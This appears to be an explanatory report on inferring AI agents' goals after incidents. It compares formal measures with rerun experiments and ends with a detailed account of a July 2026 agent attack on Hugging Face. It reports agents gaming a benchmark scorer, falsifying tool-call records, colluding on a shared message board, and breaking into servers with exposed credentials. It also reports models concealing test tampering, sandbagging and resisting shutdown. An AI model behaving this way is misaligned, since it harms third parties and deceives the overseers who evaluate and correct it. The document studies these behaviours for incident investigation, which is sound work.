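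To apply the score to an incident, investigators would have to break the agent's task into parts, test the same model on each part, and run the whole task many times in a copy of the environment. They would learn only how the agent pursued the goal in the prompt. A low score for the backup would mean the agent made little use of its abilities on the backup, perhaps because it was pursuing something else or because its training had rewarded finishing quickly. To get a score for the credential store, they would have to ask the model openly to reach it, and a model that refused would look incapable.

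The method also assumes that models try hard on the short tests. If a model holds back on those as well, it will seem less able than it is, and its score will be too high.

Xu and Rivera's earlier ratio doesn't account for ability. If their classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from optimising a random goal rather than from random choice, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Another version is designed to detect policies that suit goals with only a few rewarded states, since such goals require planning further ahead. But both versions are designed to detect near-optimal policies, so they may not distinguish a policy that pursues a distant goal clumsily from one with no goal.

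### A key with no use

Arghal and colleagues compared each move that GPT-OSS-20B made in their grids with the best moves found by a path-finding algorithm. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) to 78.7% in the largest (15 by 15). It also fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

They then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. The agent's performance did not change significantly. This counts against some device hypotheses because, for example, an agent that just tended to go right would do much worse in a mirrored grid. Investigators with a copy of a network could run a similar test by renaming or reordering the machines.

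The useless key is harder to interpret. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it. When the key was needed to open a locked door, the agent always collected it and reached the goal. In another grid, where two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association interfered with the task in the prompt. Someone reading these logs could still reasonably conclude that the agent wanted keys. A similar association might draw an agent to a server called "credentials", even if the agent had no use for passwords.

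The 75% is also less striking than it sounds. In an open grid, up to half of all random moves bring the agent closer to any given square. Because 97.2% of the agent's moves in the grid without a door were optimal, moves that were both wrong and towards the key made up only about 2% of all its moves there. An investigator who starts from an agent's mistakes, as most do after an incident, could see a strong tendency to move towards the key that is barely visible in the full log.

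A single run is very weak evidence of such a pull. If an agent with no interest in keys would take either path half the time, one run along the key's path favours a pull of the observed strength by only 0.673/0.5, or 1.35 to 1. It would typically take about 50 runs to reach 20 to 1.

### Reading the agent's map

Some wrong moves make sense if the agent was mistaken about where things were. To look for such mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network that takes the language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) as input and predicts what each square contains. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It often missed walls, but on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

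They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. The share was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This conclusion calls for caution because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves will match the decoded map by luck. The decoded map also predicted the agent's moves less well overall than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%), which Arghal and colleagues attribute to reducing a blurry map to one position each for the agent and the goal. In preliminary experiments, replacing activations in a single layer did not change what the agent did, so the probe may be decoding information that the agent doesn't act on.

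A reliable probe would still be useful after an incident. If an agent deleted a production database, a probe of its activations might show whether it had mistaken the database for a test copy. Logs don't normally include activations, but anyone who has the model's weights and the full text it received can recompute them. For a closed model, only the developer can do this. Training the probe would also require many examples in which the truth is known, which are easy to generate for grids but much harder for company networks.

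### Whether repeated failures point the same way

An agent that fails in the same way every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that fails differently each time seems merely confused. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure the difference. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

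Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the individual results scatter around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the tasks:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

At 0, all the errors are systematic, and at 1, they are all inconsistent.

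The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered exam questions and questions about AI safety, and some also fixed bugs in real software, where unit tests checked the results. In all of these settings, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also found this when they compared different runs of the same task, even though longer runs succeeded about as often as shorter ones. This suggests that the pattern isn't explained by harder tasks taking longer alone. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

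Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an investigator would have some reason to suspect a malfunction in any long agent run before reading the log. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle whether future failures will look this way.

The measure itself also has problems. Suppose investigators rerun the backup agent 30 times, and each time it either completes the backup, enters the credential store, deletes files or hangs. The table uses one of the paper's versions of the calculation, which represents each outcome as a vector with a single 1 and takes its squared distance from the correct one.

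| Endings of 30 runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 enter the credential store | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 enter the store, 10 delete files, 10 hang | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 15 complete the backup, 15 enter the store | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 27 complete the backup, 3 enter the store | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The agent in the last row fails only by entering the credential store, but it gets a much higher incoherence score than the agent that fails in three different ways, because the variance includes the difference between successes and failures. An agent that rarely fails therefore gets a high incoherence score even if all its failures are alike.

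The LessWrong user RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as very incoherent but could still have a harmful goal. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as perfectly coherent. Someone replying on the paper's behalf accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the variance lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

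Investigators who can rerun an agent should report how its failures were distributed. "Three of 30 runs failed, and all three entered the credential store" is more informative than "90% incoherent". This pattern still wouldn't establish a goal, since a retry script would also end up in the same place each time.

Investigators must also decide what the right result was, because bias is defined relative to it. Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with definite right answers for this reason. After an incident, the user and the developer may disagree about what the agent should have done.

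None of this works with a single log. The mean of one result is that result, so the variance is zero, the entire error counts as bias, and every incident would look perfectly systematic. With *N* runs, the variance measured around their own mean is expected to be only (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true variance, which is half with two runs and 97% with 30.

The steps of a single log can't be treated as repeated trials, because they aren't independent. In the invented log, the agent tried another key after each of the four refusals when it should have stopped. That looks very consistent, but the agent may have misread its task once, at the start, and acted on that misreading from then on. In another run, it might have read the task correctly. The email assistant that lost an instruction and then deleted more than 200 messages was consistent in the same way.

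Even 30 reruns may be too few. If the failure occurs in one run in a hundred, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 will reproduce it. Finding out whether such failures tend toward the same outcome could take hundreds of runs, each starting from the same prompts, model version and state of the network.

### Clumsiness and malfunction

Consistent failure can also come from a lack of ability. RobertM objects that Hägele and colleagues' bias term doesn't distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is inclined to do something else. Arghal and colleagues raise the same problem for behavioural measures in general. They had planned to include grids in which the agent sees only the squares near its path, but GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. An observer might have concluded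 that these agents weren't looking for the goal, although their prompt told them to.

Under the formula from Everitt and colleagues, the backup agent's score depends heavily on its capability. Suppose the result is the number of steps at which the agent took the best action for the assigned backup. It did so at three of eight steps, and random choice would average two. If tests show that the agent can take the best action at all eight steps, its score is (3 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 17%. If it can do so at only three, its score is 100%. The same log could therefore come from a capable agent that made little effort on the backup or a less capable one that did its best. Both scores are uncertain, because an agent choosing at random would take the best action at three or more steps in 32% of logs.

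Testing the agent's abilities can rule out a lack of ability, but a score of 17% would still fit either a malfunction or a different goal. The tests can also mislead if their conditions differ from those of the incident. The email assistant could presumably follow an instruction that it could see, so it would have passed a test with a fresh memory, but it could no longer see the instruction when it began deleting messages. Investigators should therefore test an agent with the memory, tools and permissions it had during the incident.

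## Rerunning an agent to test a suspected goal

Two explanations can fit the same log equally well but predict different behavior in another situation. For example, a porter who checks a safe because he wants its contents should lose interest once he learns that it is empty, while a porter on fixed rounds will check its door as usual. Investigators who can rerun an agent can deliberately change its situation. These changes, called interventions, can distinguish a goal from a fixed routine even when the original log can't.

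### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this kind of experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so 25% of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it goes left.

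If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that 75% of the time the mouse ends up on the side opposite the one it headed for. Setting off to the left is then the best way to arrive on the right. A clockwork mouse built to turn right would do so in all three situations.

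The test works only if the mouse can find out about the change. If the experimenters secretly move the cheese once, a hungry mouse will go to the usual place, just as the clockwork one does. Kenton and colleagues call such a move an object-level intervention because it sets the outcome of a single trial. A mechanism intervention changes the rule behind the outcomes, such as the 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. It applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn the new rule and adapt.

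A language model can usually adapt only to what it reads during a run, so investigators who secretly moved a credential store would learn little. They would have to announce the move in the prompt or in a file the agent opens. Doing so stretches the definition somewhat, since the definition generally excludes trained policies.

Adapting to a change doesn't prove that a system has a goal. A simple device that turns towards the smell of cheese would also adapt if the cheese were moved from right to left. The method therefore also tests the system when its choice has no effect, for example by putting the mouse on a random square whatever it does. A mouse that moves to get cheese then has no reason to respond to the cheese's position, but the smell-following device still turns towards it.

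Another check shows whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. An investigator could run the same check on an agent that sought passwords. If the backup server accepted the backup without a login, an agent that wanted passwords only to finish its task should stop looking for them.

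Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best policy in every situation and always break ties in the same way, and the experimenters must be able to make each variable respond to the others however they like. AI agents make mistakes and act partly at random, so investigators have to compare how often a behavior occurs over many runs instead of looking for a complete change. The full procedure also tries every combination of settings, which is feasible for a mouse on three squares but not for a company network, so investigators have to pick a few changes for which the explanations predict different behavior.

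### Model forensics

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda have developed an informal version of this approach for language models. They first called it model incrimination and later model forensics. They use it to find out whether a model that did something alarming meant to defy its users or was merely confused.

*Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about its motives. They then change the prompt or the environment in ways that should affect its behaviour differently under each hypothesis. Because nobody knows the true motive, the investigators rely on agreement between independent experiments. Using the reasoning only to suggest hypotheses is sensible, because even an unfaithful explanation can suggest a useful experiment.

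The paper applies the protocol in six simulated environments. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, also describes several investigations in detail. The table gives five cases from the team's work.

| Model and behaviour | Experiment | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 warns investors about a company's client | Remove the troubling facts about the client | Warnings fall from 65% to 0% | Mainly ethical concern, with several smaller motives |
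| DeepSeek R1 conceals tampering with a test | Attribute the tampering to an employee instead of an earlier copy of R1 | Concealment falls from 46.9% to 7.4% | R1 tries to be consistent with its earlier copy |
| Kimi K2 Thinking reads the answer to a guessing game from a file | Restart it from two different opening paragraphs | It cheats in 65.3% or 37.7% of runs | Cheating depends on whether it begins by reasoning about the test itself |
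| Kimi K2 Thinking bypasses a check on its code | Reduce the number of errors it has to fix | It bypasses the check less often | It avoids effort |
| DeepSeek R1 deliberately does badly on a maths test | Clarify that the user isn't asking for a low score | The behaviour largely disappears | It misread what the user wanted |

The team also concluded that the most capable models cheat strategically, while weaker models do not.

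The code-checking case shows how hard it is to prove that a model has nothing to hide. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed the check in 13% of runs. The team then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, reasoning that a model concealing a workaround would prefer a narrow review. It didn't choose the narrow review more often after bypassing the check. But it may have suspected a test or failed to see how the choice could help it, so the team reported only that they had found no substantial evidence of deliberate defiance.

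None of the five investigations found a hidden hostile goal. The models may well not have had one, but these results don't show whether the protocol would detect such a goal.

### Why Kimi K2.5 warned the investors

In the whistleblowing case, the researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's documents included a legal review, which showed that its main client was a security agency in Myanmar that used its product to track an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

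Singh and Kroiz then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance content with something harmless | 0% |
| Remove the ethical problem by having the product track vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Remove the sentence about an automated workflow that people rarely check | 51% |
| State that the investors face no risk | 54% |
| Add a legal assessment that finds the work lawful | 56% |
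| Move the client to Sweden | 59% |
| State that telling the investors would seriously damage the company | 64% |

The drop from 65% to 0% showed that the model was responding to the surveillance content, but not that it had a goal, because a fixed rule such as "if a document describes abuse, add a warning" would produce the same drop. The smell-following device would also stop turning if someone took the cheese away.

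In another experiment, Singh and Kroiz varied who would receive the email. This comes closer to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because it changed what a warning could achieve but left the surveillance content in place. The model added a warning in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 65% for investors and 56% for a potential buyer of the company. The rate was only 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Singh and Kroiz infer that the model was mainly protecting people who were about to make a financial decision, since a model with the goal of exposing the abuse should have warned the reporter and the regulator too. This seems plausible, though a warning might also just look out of place in an email to a landlord.

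An investigator who changes only one thing at a time can miss a cause. Moving the client to Sweden had no clear effect by itself, but after the researchers removed several other reasons to warn the investors, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

Investigators can rarely test every combination of changes, because even 12 optional changes give 4,096 combinations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of its test environments and used statistics to estimate how much each one affected the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Six of these features, such as a threat to the agent's continued operation or the presence of monitoring, should matter to an agent that seeks survival or more resources. If changing those six had little effect, the case for such a motive would be weaker.

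Detecting a small effect also requires many runs. By the usual sample-size formula, about 40 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 35%, while a fall from 65% to 59% would take about 1,000 runs of each.

A model's stated reasons can mislead, though asking for them would take much less work than rerunning it. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify each edit, it cited investor protection in 100% of the runs with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical problem had by far a larger effect than removing any other single motive. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, however, it put human rights first.

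Hypothetical questions may be even less reliable. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models' stated willingness to take shortcuts had almost no correlation (0.08) with how often they cheated. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut only twice in a set of hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in all 120 of its coding episodes.

### Resisting shutdown, and the dispute over o3

Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The models had been told to allow the shutdown but also to finish the problems, and they couldn't do both.

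If a model resists shutdown because the prompt doesn't establish which instruction takes priority, clarifying the prompt should end the resistance, whereas a model with a goal of staying running would still have reason to resist. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared.

This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, but the model could still have had a weak one that a firm order overrode. Investigators could test for a weak drive by leaving the order vague and shutting the model down only after it had solved the last problem. A model that had resisted in order to finish its work would then have no reason to resist, but a model with a drive for self-preservation would still have one.

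The team's work on the maths test led to a dispute over the same issue. The models found a document saying that they would lose their deployment and their knowledge of arithmetic if they scored above 50%. DeepSeek R1's reasoning showed uncertainty about whether the user wanted it to fail. The team tried two ways of removing the confusion without ordering the model to do well. In the first, they cut a sentence about deployment from the prompt and marked the warning as a note for developers. In the second, they moved the warning into a list of deleted text, with a remark that the model was not supposed to see it. Both changes largely eliminated the deliberate failures in R1 and OpenAI's o3, and the team concluded that confusion explained nearly all of this behaviour in both models.

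A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 objected that, in those tests, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when the score had other consequences. This was true even for some prompts that did not mention deployment. The researcher argued that a model that had merely misread its instructions shouldn't be so selective. The team replied that they had worded their conclusion too strongly. They stood by it for R1, whose full reasoning they could read, but said the evidence on o3 was consistent with confusion and far from conclusive.

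The critic also argued that one can almost always find some set of changes that makes bad behaviour disappear. This is a serious problem when the model's developer hired the investigator, who may be glad to stop at the first harmless explanation. A change supports such an explanation only if it removes the supposed confusion and leaves the suspected motive intact. Agreeing on the changes before rerunning the agent would help, as would including some that should make the behaviour more common if the suspected motive is real.

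### Two changes for the backup agent

The backup agent's log is equally consistent with the retry script (N after OK, K after DENIED) and with an intruder looking for the credential store without a map. To tell them apart, the investigators need situations in which the script's rules are a bad way to search.

One such change puts a clearly labelled credential store on the second machine and lets the agent open files in addition to its four usual actions. An intruder looking for passwords should stop there and open the store, whereas the script should move on, as it does after every OK.

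The other change adds a notice to each refusal, stating that the locked machine holds no passwords and that the credential store is on the next machine, which is open. The intruder should then move on to the open machine, while the script should try another key on the locked one.

| Explanation | Labelled store on the second machine | Notice after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Retry script | Moves on (N) | Tries another key (K) |
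| Search for credentials | Opens the store | Moves on (N) |
| Search for a server that will take the backup | Ignores the store | Probably moves on (N) |

The last row is the reason for making both changes. An agent that obeys the notice isn't following the script, but its goal might only be to find somewhere to write the backup. Its response to the labelled store would help settle which goal it has.

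With the probabilities used earlier (0.75 for the predicted action and 1/12 for each of the others), the likelihood ratio shifts ninefold in favour of the search each time the agent moves on after reading the notice. Two separate reruns with that result would favour it by 81 to 1. Two well-chosen reruns can therefore provide more evidence than any number of extra steps like those in the log.

If the agent keeps trying keys despite the notice, that supports the script explanation, but the agent may also have overlooked the notice or distrusted it. Its written reasoning can help distinguish these possibilities. When Singh and Kroiz told Kimi K2.5 that a warning would harm the company, this had no effect, but the model's reasoning often mentioned the harm, so it hadn't missed the new information. The investigators should also rerun the unchanged setup. If the agent no longer tries keys even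 there, they have failed to reproduce the incident and can't learn its cause from the altered versions.

### Access to the model and its surroundings

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* organises investigations by the investigator's level of access. The table adds what each level would allow in a rerun.

| Access | Typical investigator | Available evidence | Possible reruns |
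|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Weights, training data and the training process | The exact model, with a view of its internal activations |
| Grey-box | A company that deployed someone else's model | Logs, prompts, document stores, tool calls and configuration | The company's own software and documents, with whatever model the provider now offers |
| Black-box | A regulator or outside response team | Inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour | New queries to the live system, or tests on a substitute model |

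The paper's running example is a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has grey-box access, so if it suspects a corrupted entry in its document store, it can delete the entry, rerun the assistant and see whether the bad advice stops. The developer can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with black-box access can only question the assistant or experiment on a similar model, and must report its findings with less confidence.

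In practice, investigators often have less access than this. A team might have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt. Outside investigators may have no access to the model at all, as with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

A company that can still call the model may get a different version from the one in the incident, because providers sometimes update models without notice. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* identifies proving the model version as an unsolved problem. If the agent behaves differently in a rerun, the cause could therefore be the update instead of the intervention. Running the original and altered setups side by side, in random order, would guard against this, but it wouldn't recover the version that caused the incident.

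### From the rerun back to the incident

To rebuild the agent's environment, investigators need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Websites and other live services will have changed since then. A language model can imitate their responses, but the rerun will then include its mistakes. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz and Singh warn that test environments can be contrived in many ways, and a hasty reconstruction can be contrived too.

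The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In the whistleblowing case, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it warned the investors about as often in those runs as in the others. This is somewhat reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

The opposite mistake also occurs. According to Anthropic's assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A rerun in an obvious simulation might reproduce the upload, but it wouldn't show what the model would do if it believed the harm was real. Investigators could strengthen the evidence that the internet is real across reruns and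 see whether the uploads become rarer.

Rerunning an exact copy of the model in the same environment wouldn't replay the incident, because a language model's output is partly random. Each rerun is a new sample from the same policy. In the guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking's opening paragraph alone greatly affected how often it cheated. Investigators can therefore use reruns to establish what tends to make an agent misbehave, but the run that caused the incident may have been an exception.

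Investigators can reduce this problem by rerunning the agent from different points before the damage, each time keeping the saved record up to that point, including the written reasoning. Suppose the backup agent enters the credential store in 10% of reruns from step 1, 15% from step 4 and 90% from step 6. In that case, something in steps 4 and 5 made the break-in likely, and the investigators can remove or alter parts of those steps to find out what.

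## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Rerunning an agent requires access to the model that caused the incident. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented agent incident so far, the outside investigators couldn't run the main model. But they had the written reasoning of more than a thousand agents, which few investigators will ever get. The case is a good test of whether anyone could have applied the formal measures, and of how much evidence the measures miss by ignoring what agents write.

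### Five days in July

ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent gets a target program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each of which was supposed to be isolated from the others (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the vulnerability didn't allow a break-in.

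Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board in a shared store of software packages, and others soon found it. Within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the intended way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, which did not exist.

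On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it got Hugging Face's servers to release private files, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the following day.

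Identifying the attacker took longer than the attack itself. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it a day later as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

### How the investigators inferred motive

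OpenAI brought in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning.

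Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. They had it search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving humans. They then read selected passages themselves.

To study motive, they took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had the model tag each agent's apparent reasons. An agent could have several.

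| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so the tags alone do little to separate those motives. The model also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was learning about the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues caution that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want a transcript to learn how the scorer had treated it. They had no time to check the tags in detail.

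The investigators inferred motive from the agents' stated reasons, the messages on the board and the projects the agents worked on. Their method includes no formal goal-directedness score.

### From stealing answers to fooling the scorer

The attack was first explained publicly as an attempt to steal test solutions. On 21 July, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the models had broken in "to obtain" them, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same motive. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR and Redwood told Forlini that when the agents attacked, they already knew how to generate the answer to any task.

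Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's later, broader explanation that the actions came from attempts to complete its cybersecurity evaluations. This is compatible with the investigators' finding, because an agent might break into Hugging Face to study the scorer so that it could pass the test. It is also compatible with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The agents were trying to get a pass, while the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability.

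The change of explanation can be set out as inverse planning, but this requires separating two meanings of "stealing answers". An agent might want the flag itself, or it might want a worked exploit, which is a record of someone breaking in by the intended route. Having the flag would not satisfy an agent that wanted the exploit.

The table compares four actions by agents on the board with what each goal predicts for an agent that can already compute its flag.

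| Observed behaviour | Wants the flag | Wants a worked exploit | Wants to pass, and believes the scorer reads transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept working instead of submitting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Falsified records of its own tool calls | No | No | Yes |
| Left scripts behind to report on the scorer | No | No | Yes |
| Searched Hugging Face for other agents' runs | No | Yes | Yes |

Wijk and colleagues made no such calculation, but the noise rule from the invented log gives a rough estimate. By that rule, each match counts for a factor of nine, so these behaviours are 81 times as likely under the last goal as under the goal of getting a worked exploit, and 6,561 times as likely as under the goal of getting the flag.

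Those figures are not literal estimates, because different agents took the actions in the table and the actions were included because they separate the goals. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. It is also consistent with the fact that many agents were already confident their task was impossible, and so had little reason to expect that a worked exploit existed.

The attack itself did little to distinguish the last two goals, because both predict a search of Hugging Face's private data. The behaviour that helped distinguish them happened inside OpenAI, mostly before the attack. An investigator with only Hugging Face's server logs would have had little reason to abandon theft as the explanation.

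The calculation also depends on giving the modelled agent a false belief about the scorer. If an analyst instead gave it the correct belief, that the scorer checked only the flag, its best way to pass would be to submit the flag at once, as in the first column. Without the false belief, the goal of passing the test would predict the agents' behaviour 6,561 times worse than with it. The analyst might conclude that the agents had lost interest in the test, even though they were going to extraordinary lengths to pass it.

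There is also a device hypothesis, that agents simply joined whatever most others on the board were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, often with little deliberation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. A rule of joining the busiest project predicts their joining about as well as any goal does.

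Agents that acted differently from the others are more informative. One agent was the first to propose leaving scripts behind to report on the scorer, but it later deleted its own, reasoning that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another agent, PHASEONE[big], coordinated much of the board's work and hoped that Hugging Face might host the programs the agents had to break into. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

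### What the formal measures would have needed

Any of the measures would first need a list of actions. The investigators had software sort messages into 56 kinds of work, then merged these into broader groups. The software was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators combined the two. The choice of list would greatly affect a MEG score, whose maximum per decision is 4.03 nats with 56 kinds of work and 1.79 with six.

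They would also need a model of the environment, which here included OpenAI's internal systems, Hugging Face's production servers and about 1,200 other agents. An attack graph might show how many steps it took to reach a given Hugging Face server, but it wouldn't show what a clue about the scorer was worth to an agent that misunderstood how the scorer worked.

That misunderstanding creates a problem for MEG. No action could help an agent get past a transcript check that didn't exist, so every agent would score zero for that goal, as a mouse would for seeking cheese in a grid without any. MEG could be positive for the goal of learning about the real scorer, because one agent discovered the beginning of the command that ran it.

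The seven tags could serve as a list of candidate goals, but the investigators arrived at them after reading the transcripts. On 21 July, an analyst might have listed stealing solutions, extortion and sabotage. Inverse planning would probably have assigned a very high probability to stealing solutions, because the better explanation wasn't on the list.

Each method has further requirements of its own.

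| Method | What it would need | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | The agents' beliefs about the scorer | These appear in messages and reasoning, which the method doesn't use |
| Agent-or-device test | Rules such as "join the busiest project" | Each agent's context includes everything it had read on the board |
| MEG | An environment in which to run comparison policies | Nobody has a copy of the systems as they were |
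| Effort relative to ability | Separate tests of the model's skills | Outsiders couldn't run the main model, and many tasks were impossible |
| Error-incoherence | Independent runs of the same task | Agents with the same task shared their work |

The effort score would be undefined for impossible tasks, even with full access to the model. If no amount of skill can produce a legitimate pass, an agent using its full abilities does no better than one choosing at random, so the formula divides by zero.

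Interventions would have been the most useful addition. The obvious one is to tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass should then submit the flag and stop, while agents that wanted access to Hugging Face for some other reason should carry on. But OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Investigators could try the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, though its agents made up only about 5% of those involved and might respond differently from the research model's.

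METR had asked for more before the investigation began. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wanted them to search the training data for similar incidents.

### One agent or the whole group

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. Several agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Volunteering looks like a mistake if an analyst assumes that each agent's goal was to pass its own task, but it was often the best available action if the goal was to help the board find a cheat.

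The volunteers weren't necessarily altruists. Agents that had already seen a computed flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their transcript and fail them, so they thought they had little to lose. One of them, which still had a very large budget, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The formula with β shows how much this matters. With β at 5, an agent that cares only about its own pass, which is worth 1, volunteers 48% of the time if volunteering lowers its chance of passing by 2 percentage points, and 8% of the time if it lowers that chance by 50 points. If an agent that wanted to help the others would volunteer 90% of the time in either case, a single act of volunteering is evidence for altruism by about 1.9 to 1 when the agent was poisoned, and by about 12 to 1 when it had a good chance of passing.

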